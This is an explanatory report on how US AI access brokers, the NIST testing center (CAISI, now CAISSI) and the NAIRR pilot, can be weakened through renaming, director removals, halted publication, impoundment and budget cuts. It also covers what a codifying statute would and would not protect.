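# Protecting AI research access institutions from changes of government and budget cuts

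## What an AI access broker depends on, and how a government can undo it

An AI access broker is an intermediary that arranges access to models, computing power or data between AI companies and the researchers or evaluators who want to study AI. Brokers exist because a few companies own the most capable systems and decide who may examine them, and because most universities cannot afford the hardware for serious AI research. Most brokers are young and small, and many are part of a government department, where an election or a budget cut can shut them down.

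Older public institutions have faced the same danger, and legislators have tried to protect them with founding statutes, fixed terms for board members, money voted years ahead, and endowments. These are forms of insulation, meaning any legal or financial arrangement that makes it slower or harder for a government to abolish, underfund or redirect an institution. How well each form works depends on what the institution needs to function, and on which of those needs a government can cut off without anyone else's approval.

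### Two brokers at work

The US government's testing center arranges access to AI models before their release. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the present administration's term for AI. A developer signs an agreement with the center and hands over an unreleased model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that the testers can see what it can do. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests, some of which can take place in classified settings. When NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*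 in May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a pilot program, coordinated by the National Science Foundation (NSF), that gives American researchers and teachers computing time, data and credits for commercial models. Applicants write a proposal of under three pages, which at least two reviewers read. A committee then matches successful proposals to particular machines or services, sometimes reducing the amount. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), every resource provider, including companies, has a representative on that committee, but applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the other providers. Applicants get a decision within three months and must use what they receive within twelve. OpenAI and Anthropic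 are among the suppliers. The NSF counts over 800 research projects since 2024 and more than 25 private partners.

### What a broker needs

Both bodies run on four things: legal authority, money, leadership and staff, and the cooperation of developers.

Legal authority is the power to sign agreements with companies, keep their secrets and spend public funds on the work. A statute or a minister's instruction can confer it, but the instruction lasts only as long as ministers want it to. The American testing center signed agreements with developers before 2026, then renegotiated them without needing a legislative vote. NIST said this was to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

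An access broker needs money for salaries, secure computers and, in NAIRR's case, the publicly funded share of the hardware. Its staff are harder to replace than its funding or equipment. AI developers also want to hire the people who can evaluate frontier models, and a set of tests becomes much less useful once the people who built it have left.

Unlike the other things a broker depends on, the cooperation of developers can't be secured by a budget law. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's agreements with developers as voluntary. NAIRR depends partly on gifts. At its launch in 2024, FedScoop reported, the chipmaker Nvidia offered $30 million in support, of which $24 million was time on its DGX computing platform. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluations and social impacts,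 and Anthropic gave ten climate researchers access to its Claude model. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud as "on pause", along with the cloud services of Amazon and Google. They gave no reason, but projects may simply have claimed everything the donors had contributed. The pilot's call for proposals, which the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility published as *NAIRR Program*, warned that some resources might drop out when that happened. Even so, a broker that relies on gifts has to keep asking for them, and a company that gives partly to please a government has less reason to give when the government loses interest.

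### Six ways to undo one

A government that wants to be rid of a broker, or to turn it to other purposes, can:

- abolish it;
- give it a new name and a new mandate, keeping the offices and the budget line;
- dismiss its leaders, and either appoint more agreeable ones or leave the posts empty;
- shrink its budget;
- leave unspent the money that the legislature has voted for it;
- stop it from publishing what it finds.

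Only some of these steps require a law. Abolishing a body created by statute normally takes another statute, but a minister who created one by directive can abolish it with a second directive. In the United States, Congress has to vote for the smaller budget. The executive can attempt everything else on the list alone, at least until a court blocks it. The last step is probably the easiest, because the staff keep their jobs and go on testing, the accounts look normal, and an outsider cannot easily tell a suppressed report from a late one. It also removes most of the body's value, which lies in telling others what a model can do.

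The law also doesn't clearly distinguish weakening a public body from managing it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decides whether an agency has unlawfully held back money. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* lists a recent decision that the Institute of Museum and Library Services broke the law when it reduced its functions. In July 2025, GAO looked at layoffs in three oversight offices of the Department of Homeland Security and found no violation.

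### The path of a dollar

In the US system, funding something takes a chain of separate legal acts by different people, though from outside it looks like one decision. Suppose a dollar is going to a broker inside a federal agency.

Federal funding starts as an authorization, a law that creates a body or sets a spending ceiling for it. The Congressional Budget Office gives the usual wording as "there is authorized to be appropriated", followed by a sum. An authorization doesn't itself provide any money. In 2022 Congress authorized $17.8 billion for NSF for fiscal year 2026, but the administration later requested $3.9 billion, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Large sums are authorized but never appropriated. An appropriation can also allow an agency to run a program without a separate authorization.

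Before Congress approves any funding, the President proposes a budget. Agencies send their requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, which sends back the figures it will accept. Congress may ignore the resulting proposal.

The appropriation is the law that lets the agency commit public money. Congress has to pass discretionary appropriations every year, for a fiscal year that begins on October 1. If it misses that date, it can pass a continuing resolution, which provides temporary funding, typically at the previous year's level. This is a problem for a new body, which may have had no funding the previous year. If Congress passes neither, there is a funding gap, and operations that depend on annual appropriations may have to shut down.

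A small broker without its own budget line can lose its funding even in a year when Congress cuts nothing. Congress usually votes a lump sum for an account that covers several programs, and the agency can generally move money among them unless a statute restricts it. *The Executive Budget Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains this practice, called reprogramming. Congress can make reprogramming harder. Its 2023 appropriations for Homeland Security, for example, required the department to give the appropriations committees 15 days' notice before taking 10 percent or more out of any program this way.

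How Congress designates funding also matters. For fiscal 2025, Congress appropriated $234 million for NSF research equipment and facilities but designated it as emergency funding. The President determined that the need was not an emergency and canceled the funding.

The next step is apportionment, in which OMB divides the appropriation into portions, generally by quarter or by project, so that an agency does not run out of money before the year ends. OMB can attach footnotes that forbid the agency to use a portion until a stated event occurs, such as a further step by the agency itself. OMB can therefore use a rule meant to prevent overspending to hold money back. It did not routinely publish its apportionment decisions until Congress required it to in the appropriations for fiscal 2022.

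The agency then obligates the dollar by signing a contract, hiring someone or awarding a grant, which legally binds the government to pay. An agency that dislikes a program can delay this step, and GAO has found that the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, unlawfully withheld grant money. Once the agency has obligated the dollar, it is much safer, because Congress can cancel only the part of an appropriation that agencies have not yet obligated.

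The last step is the outlay, or payment. A dollar that the agency never commits expires, usually on September 30. The agency can't make new commitments with expired money, but it can use it to settle old ones for five more years.

### Impoundment, and the calendar

A rescission is a law that cancels money Congress has already appropriated. An impoundment is the executive's delay or refusal to spend that money. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after presidents had refused to spend appropriated money. The Act allows a temporary delay, called a deferral, for a few practical reasons such as contingencies and savings. It also lets the President propose a rescission for any reason, including policy, and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress does not approve it within that time, the President must release the money, and GAO can sue if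 the President does not.

In a "pocket rescission", the President proposes cancelling money fewer than 45 days before it expires and withholds it until then, so it lapses without Congress's agreement. In August 2025 President Trump did this with $4.9 billion of foreign aid, and the Supreme Court declined to step in. The Court gave weight to the President's authority over foreign affairs, according to Freking (2026) in the Associated Press report *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026), an Executive Watch newsletter column hostile to the policy, points out that the Court held only that the plaintiffs probably had no right to sue, and left the legality of the maneuver undecided.

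On September 25, 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year, the President tried the tactic on domestic spending. He proposed rescinding more than $800 million from 11 accounts, and OMB withheld the money by reapportioning it. Within four days, GAO concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that the act does not permit withholding funds through their expiry date. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, expected the courts to settle the question. The sum is small by federal standards, but the foreign-affairs argument that counted in 2025 is much harder to make for domestic programs such as AI access brokers.

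A pocket rescission works only on money with an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) concludes that a President can delay spending money that has no expiry date but cannot wait for it to lapse. Congress therefore gives funding some protection when it appropriates it without a time limit. The maneuver also doesn't work on money that a statute requires the agency to pay out, for instance by a formula among the states.

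| Kind of money | How it becomes available | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One-year discretionary | Congress votes it for a single fiscal year | A smaller vote or none; slow spending; a pocket rescission every September |
| Multi-year | Congress votes it once, for more than one fiscal year | A rescission; a pocket rescission as the last year closes |
| No-year | Congress votes it once, with no expiry date | A rescission; a temporary withholding |
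| Advance | Congress votes it now for a later fiscal year | A rescission, even before the money becomes available |
| Mandatory | A standing law provides it, usually without a yearly vote | A change to that law; automatic across-the-board cuts |

These kinds of funding overlap. Advance money, for instance, may last for one year, for several, or indefinitely once it arrives. A body that already has next year's advance money can keep working through a funding gap that forces others to close.

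### How a British spending review differs

Britain has no real counterpart to this chain. In a spending review, the Treasury, the finance ministry, settles how much each department may spend for several years at a time. The department then divides its share among its own bodies, which include the AI Security Institute. Parliament still votes on the money annually, but by long custom it approves what ministers ask for, and ministers may spend less than it approves. A British body can therefore plan further ahead than an American one funded by yearly appropriations, but its funding has weaker legal protection because a spending review is a government decision that the next government can reopen. Congress sometimes refuses a President's request to cut an agency's budget, but Parliament rarely blocks a cut because the ministers who want it normally command a majority there.

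### The commitment problem

All the American money in the table depends on ordinary laws, which the next legislature can repeal or amend. Economists call this a commitment problem, because whoever makes the promise today will not decide whether to keep it. Voting money early does not remove the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding* describes how Congress voted $4 billion of rental assistance for fiscal 2011 that would become available in October 2011, then took back $650 million in the next year's act.

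The Rescissions Act of 2025 was a larger case. President Trump asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion it had already appropriated, and in July Congress canceled $9 billion. This was the first time since 1992 that a President had obtained a rescission law through the 1974 act. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but the 1974 act limits debate on a rescission, so a simple majority in each house is enough. The Senate may therefore find it easier to cancel a broker's funding than to repeal the statute that created the broker.

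Insulation mostly makes an institution harder, rather than impossible, for a government to undo. It can force the government to find votes it may not have, act in the open, wait, or defend itself in court. Firm prohibitions come mainly from constitutions, which restrict the taking of private property, for example, so an institution that owns its assets is better protected than one that relies on promised future appropriations. For other institutions, insulation helps most against a government that is merely indifferent, since it will often leave alone whatever it would need a law to change. A hostile government with majorities in both houses can pass that law, while one without them will first look for methods that don't require legislation.

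## The US AI Safety Institute: a broker created without a statute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 without a statute, so administrations have been able to change it without new legislation. Since then it has had three names and, in 2026 alone, two directors and an acting head. Throughout, it has stayed inside NIST and continued to test models, with an appropriation of about $10 million a year.

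### A decision inside the Commerce Department

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal departments a long list of tasks on AI. An executive order is the President's instruction to the executive branch, and the next President can revoke it alone. Days later the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, to carry out the department's share of the tasks. Congress had no part in creating the institute, and when a bill to authorize it appeared in 2026, FedScoop noted that it still had no formal authorization. It can work lawfully without one, but its existence then depends on whoever runs the department.

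The institute began with a budget of $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 organizations, including the major AI companies, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart in the two governments' first joint evaluation.

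Those agreements were the institute's most valuable asset, and they were voluntary. Developers still had reasons to sign. Government specialists know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company's own testers may not, and a company that has let the government examine a model is in a better position if something later goes wrong.

Some legislators wanted early on to establish the center in law. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to do so two days after it was introduced, but Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* records no vote by the full House. The presidency changed hands the following January.

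### A new name instead of abolition

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. This ended the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. The voluntary agreements survived, and so did the institute, because it existed by the department's decision. But the institute no longer had a President's instruction behind it, and its staff waited more than four months to learn what the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would do with them.

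In an early bad sign for the institute, the administration left it out of an AI summit in Paris that winter. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that changed the institute's name but kept its responsibilities largely the same. The name Lutnick announced in early June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropped the word "safety". NIST (2025) presented this as a reform under the President's direction and confirmed that the center would stay within NIST.

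The new mandate, reprinted by the science policy group SSTI, made the center industry's main government contact for testing and research. It kept the voluntary agreements, focused testing on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and added a review of foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and malign influence. The center was also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a speech from a few days earlier in which Lutnick explained that people want somewhere to go to ask whether a model is safe, and said "we're not going to regulate it."

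MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name and credited support from both parties and from industry. Later events mostly support this view. The consortium carried over, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center more work, which Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* counts as 17 separate tasks. By April 2026 the center had six technical teams, including ones for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and the security of AI agents. It had also agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate models before federal offices buy them, according to NIST.

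The center survived 2025 because it was useful. Companies liked having a single office to deal with, and an administration preoccupied with China wanted someone to analyze Chinese models. No statute protected the institute, so Lutnick could have closed it with a memorandum. Protection that depends on usefulness lasts only as long as the people in charge find the body useful, and it covers only the parts of its work they value.

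The second renaming, in autumn 2026, had less to do with the center. On September 29 the President signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and agencies began to replace the words "artificial intelligence" in their materials. NASA, for example, has been revising pages such as Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). CAISI became CAISSI, and NIST's page for the center shows that its mandate is nearly the 2025 text with "AI" changed to "SI". Someone who read only the mandate would conclude that little had happened to the center since June 2025.

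### Two directors and an acting head

In April 2026 the center got a new director, Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic. The White House removed him four days after he started. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), relaying a report in The Hill, attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was then in open conflict with the administration. Directors of an AI testing center will often have worked for one of the few companies that build frontier models, because people learn the job there. If a quarrel with one company disqualifies its former employees, the pool of candidates shrinks quickly.

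Burns was replaced by Chris Fall, an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary who had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. The department gave no public reason, but *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that, according to press reports, the White House had ousted both men. The accounts agree about Burns but conflict about Fall. It is at least plausible that Fall's stay was planned to be short, since he took over within days of a dismissal.

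Arvind Raman became acting head while continuing to direct NIST. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

Meanwhile, others made the major decisions. In June the Commerce Department, to which the center belongs, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's July analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, found that the center's evaluations had little effect on the outcome, although it had apparently tested the model at issue days earlier and Fall had received a briefing on the model's capabilities. The President's chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders had more influence. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name the center among the agencies involved.

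An executive order of June 2 took this further by directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The same agencies decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. So a government can also weaken a broker by giving its most important work to another body, without dismissing anyone, cutting the broker's budget, passing a law or changing its mandate.

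The center's technical staff have a good reputation and include Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning OpenAI's models. Transformer's sources said testing was continuing much as before. But the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models in 2026 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This is weak evidence about the quality of the center's testing, because the developers write those documents and the American findings may be secret. It more strongly suggests that outsiders can learn little from the center's work.

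### The halt in publication

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In early June administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of Congress from both parties have since treated this account as fact.

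Some later accounts overstate the halt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a center that "has stopped publishing its research". But the center has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. In July, it published a joint assessment with the British institute of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Since it was renamed in the autumn, the center has also issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what a person can do. It is taking public comments on the draft until February 2027.

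The center still publishes on methods and on some Chinese models. The AI Action Plan directed it to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, but according to Khanna's letter, its latest evaluations omit this. If so, officials have held back work that the administration itself ordered, though the words "as appropriate" allow them to do so without contradicting the plan.

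Congress began asking questions in June. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked on June 26 that the center be free to continue its mission and, "to the extent possible", to publish. He argued that open findings help every other evaluator and that the center's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown businesses which models to avoid. In August Khanna asked Lutnick to give, by September 1, the specific justification for each of the two departures, the deleted web pages and the blocked reports. No one was required to answer either letter, since the majority on a committee generally holds the power to subpoena. In November the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the center and received a general statement about American leadership in super intelligence.

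A court also has little to examine if the center never publishes a report. No law requires the center to publish its evaluations, so an outside researcher who wants one cannot cite a legal duty to release it.

### Closer to the White House

Budd addressed his letter to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick, the secretary formally responsible for the center, received a copy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized reporting by The Information, helps explain the choice of recipients. It reported in October that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. It also reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials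 to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

In November the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, in which the center's officials had recently been asked "to informally report to an office of the White House", according to two former officials. The two reports may describe the same arrangement at different stages. Neither mentions a published order or a formal transfer of the center, which officially remains part of NIST.

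Critics see a loss of independence. They fear that political staff will shape decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the center will alter or mute findings that embarrass the AI industry. They can point out that, by the time of the report, the White House had already removed a director because of his former employer and officials had stopped reports on models.

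The opposing view is that a center close to the President will have more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to the administration's AI policymaking. This argument has some merit, because for much of 2026 the center produced tests that decision-makers barely used, and a small office several layers down in a large department has few ways to change that.

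Both views could turn out to be right, because they concern different audiences. A center close to the White House may have more effect on what the government does with a dangerous model. But researchers, companies and the public would gain nothing from that unless the center also published its results, and a president's advisers have more reason than a measurement agency to withhold an awkward one. Gaining influence at the risk of publishing less is bad for an access broker, though it might be acceptable for a purely governmental testing office, which the center may be becoming.

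The informality is a problem under either view. Nobody had to notify Congress, and because the arrangement rests on a request, a new request can change it. That may happen soon, since in October the President gave the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the job of coordinating AI policy across the government.

### Ten million dollars, and a loan

The center's appropriation has hardly changed. It began with $10 million, and Congress provided "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is a ceiling, so NIST may spend less on the center without defying Congress. Britain gives its counterpart many times more.

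In practice the center had about $15 million to spend in 2026. About a third of that came from outside its own appropriation, through a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which agencies use to update their computer systems. The loan money runs out after the second year and may have to be repaid from later budgets.

The center does have supporters in Congress and industry. In April 2026, members of the House asked for more money for NIST and the center in fiscal 2027, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for the office that tests their products, and the center should be careful not to seem indebted to OpenAI. Still, few small federal offices have an outside supporter of that size.

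### What the codification bill contains

In the previous Congress, a bipartisan House task force had recommended codifying the center (writing it into statute), MeriTalk reported, and in 2026 legislators tried several ways to do so. A Senate bill from February would create a similar center in law, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a broad "Great American AI Act" that would authorize $100 million a year for the center. But the draft would also block many state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), and most Democrats would not accept that.

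Obernolte then put the center into a separate bill, H.R. 9363, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), introduced on June 18 with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later, and approved a bill for NAIRR by the same margin. The committee worked from a complete replacement text, House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which orders the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. The text has no clause transferring the existing center's staff or agreements, so the secretary would have to carry them over.

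The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice the current appropriation, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, thought the center should perhaps get even more than that, but did not want to endanger the bill. The committee approved the $20 million, although every speaker on record wanted more. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that limits how much a bill can authorize, a limit that was $20 million at the time.

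The cap on technical experts caused similar trouble. The bill lets the secretary hire scientists and engineers outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary, which matters a great deal because the center competes with AI companies for staff. But it allows only 15 such hires, or two or three for each of the center's six present teams. The cap is also carelessly drafted, since it applies to personnel appointed "under this subsection", which also covers the center's ordinary staff. A literal reader could argue that the whole center may hire no more than 15 people. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap and withdrew that too.

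A sunset clause would also end the center five years after the bill becomes law. If the bill became law in early 2027, the center would close in early 2032, partway through the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money.

### What a statute would have prevented

Transformer argued that writing the center into law would help insulate it from political influence and make it hard for a hostile administration to eliminate. The bill's text supports the second claim much better than the first.

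If the bill became law, a commerce secretary could no longer close the center by memorandum or remove its duties, which include voluntary testing agreements, evaluations of American and foreign systems, and measurement research. Had it been law in 2025, that year's conversion would have had to fit within those duties. Authorization would also remove an obstacle to funding, because House rules let members object to money for a program that no law authorizes, although the House often waives those rules. The secretary would have to report the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps to two congressional committees every year, so members would not have to request this information by letter.

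The bill would not make the director's job any safer. The secretary would appoint the director, who must have suitable experience but would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so the White House could still have removed Burns in the same way. (Whether Congress could validly provide such protection depends on removal law.) The bill also doesn't prevent a long vacancy, because it gives the secretary three months to appoint the first director but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves.

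Under the bill's heading "Optional publication", the director "may" release any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This has one small advantage over the present position, which is that it explicitly gives the choice to the director. A director who wanted to publish could cite the law, though the secretary could then dismiss that director. The bill has no firmer clause, such as one requiring publication within a set time unless the director certifies a security reason to Congress.

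The center also may not publish information a company has supplied without that company's consent, and no government may use the information to regulate that company's activities. These promises help win developers' cooperation, but they also give companies grounds to contest reports on their own models, particularly since the text doesn't specify whether a test result counts as information the company supplied. Reports on American models would remain harder to publish than reports on open Chinese models, which the center can download without asking anyone.

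The bill places the center in NIST and has the secretary act through an under secretary of commerce, so a formal transfer to the White House would need another law. It also gives the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council and Kratsios's office. These provisions would secure much of the influence the administration says it wants for the center while keeping the staff at NIST. But a secretary could still tell those staff to take guidance from Kratsios or Cairncross. The bill also doesn't make any of the center's duties exclusive, so the President could still have handed cyber testing to the NSA.

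The committee had a chance to deal with these gaps only two weeks after officials had reportedly halted the center's reports. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, the official record of the session, lists amendments on AI agents, interpretability, automated AI research, child safety, loans, money and hiring, but none on the director's tenure, a duty to publish or the reporting line. Members may have judged that a bill with a unanimous vote behind it should not provoke a conflict with the White House, and a provision that did so would probably have lost Republican support.

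The bill has not become law, and the full House does not appear to have voted on it as of early December 2026. PolicyRisk's bill tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, still listed it as in committee in late August. If both houses do not pass it before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

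## The National Science Foundation and the National AI Research Resource: living on yearly appropriations

NAIRR belongs to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress established by statute in 1950. No official can therefore close NSF by memorandum, whereas the commerce secretary could have closed the testing center that way. But almost all of NSF's funding is discretionary, so Congress has to approve it again every year. Mandatory funding from visa fees, donations and a semiconductor workforce fund came to only about $229 million in 2025. Since 2025 the administration has twice asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Congress refused the first time, and the spending bills in both chambers reject the second request. Even so, NSF makes far fewer grants than it did in 2024.

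### Requests and votes

For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF, 57 percent less than Congress had approved for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress enacted $8.75 billion. In April 2026, the administration again requested about $3.9 billion.

| NSF budget, in billions | White House request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
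| Fiscal 2026 | $3.9 | $7.0 | $9.0 | $8.75 |
| Fiscal 2027 | $3.96 | $7.0 | $8.83 (draft) | None yet |

The cut Congress did make in 2026 was smaller than it looks. The 2025 total of $9.06 billion includes the $234 million of emergency-designated money that the President canceled. Without that money, NSF had about $8.83 billion in 2025, and its 2026 budget was only about 1 percent lower.

Congress has not finished the 2027 bill. A House subcommittee approved the $7 billion figure on April 30 by 8 votes to 6, with every Democrat opposed (McKenzie, 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). The Senate's Republican-led committee did not publish its proposal until November 12. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) calls it a modest increase. The bill's text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science*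 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), is still marked as a draft for the committee's own use. NSF is operating under a continuing resolution that expires on December 11. The final science budgets for 2026 were closer to the Senate's figures than to the House's (Scientific American, *US lawmakers vote to cut science spending—but reject Trump’s sweeping reductions*), and the same may happen again.

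Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, argues that NSF's standing in the executive branch has collapsed while the appropriations committees have never stopped defending it. The voting record supports his claim about the committees, but their support has not brought growth. Widder (2026) calculates in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the 2026 appropriation buys almost exactly what NSF's budget bought in 2006.

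### Grants canceled and grants never made

In spring 2025 NSF halted grants under the administration, which did not wait for Congress to agree. NSF had then received only about a quarter of the money Congress had appropriated for the year. Matthew Lawrence, an administrative law specialist at Emory University, told Scientific American that the Impoundment Control Act required NSF to notify Congress of such a halt, and that the halt would be unlawful without that notice.

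NSF also terminated active grants, eventually more than 1,600 of them, worth over $1 billion. Organizations representing thousands of scientists sued, but in September 2025 a federal judge declined to stop the terminations while the case continued (The Guardian, 2025). A few weeks earlier, in a dispute over canceled health research grants, the Supreme Court had indicated that such claims probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to revive a grant. Obligated funds are therefore less secure than they appear, because the agency can cancel the award and leave the researcher to sue for compensation.

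In 2026 the larger loss came from grants that NSF never made. By mid-September it had awarded 6,200 grants and committed $6.3 billion, compared with 8,600 grants and $8.1 billion at the same point in 2025 (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). 2025 was already a poor year. Grant Witness (2026), a nonprofit that tracks federal grants, found that NSF made no awards for more than a week in June 2026. van Deelen (2026) reported the same month that NSF had cut the budgets of hundreds of its programs by up to 30 percent.

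Over the full fiscal year, NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). Much of this money seems to have been set aside for a White House project called Grand Research Challenges. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, cites a report in Nature that the White House was holding back $1 billion of NSF's budget for the project.

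NSF has offered innocent explanations. A spokesman told Physics Today (*The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences*, 2026) that the government shutdown of autumn 2025 had affected the timing of awards, and that longer and larger grants spare researchers paperwork. Republicans on the House Science Committee said in June that the total NSF had issued was "very commensurate" with earlier years. By September the agency was $1.8 billion behind, which made that claim hard to maintain. The shutdown also doesn't explain why NSF expects to make over 30 percent fewer grants in most of the physical sciences in 2027. NSF published that plan in August, before Congress had approved the funding.

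To prevent some of this, Congress had told NSF in a report accompanying the 2026 spending law that none of its directorates, the divisions that fund particular fields, should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, finds that all six traditional research directorates fell below that floor. Together they lost $860 million, while the directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46 percent. The total appropriation for the research account was $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026.

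So Congress controlled the total funding but lost control of how it was divided. It had put the 5 percent limit in a report accompanying the appropriation, and such instructions generally don't bind an agency as the law's text does. In its 2027 report, the Senate complains that NSF disregarded the limit and asks for more timely funding announcements, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. To make the limit binding, Congress needs to put it in the law itself.

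The agency has also lost about a third of its staff since January 2025, which would probably slow grantmaking even under an administration that wanted to speed it up. An acting director had been in charge for sixteen months by September 2026, and the White House dismissed the agency's entire governing board in April.

### How paying in advance reduces the number of grants

NSF can also commit its entire budget and still support fewer researchers. Many research grants run for several years, and an agency can commit the money one year at a time or all at once when the grant begins, which is called forward funding. The university draws the cash gradually either way, but with forward funding the whole grant comes out of the first year's appropriation.

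Suppose a program has $30 million a year, and each grant costs $100,000 a year for three years. If the program commits money one year at a time, it can support 300 grants, with 100 each in their first, second and third years. It then switches to forward funding, and each new grant takes the full $300,000 from the current year's budget. The program still owes yearly installments on grants begun under the old method.

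| Year | Owed on earlier grants | Left for new grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $20 million | $10 million | 100 |
| First year after | $20 million | $10 million | 33 |
| Second year after | $10 million | $20 million | 66 |
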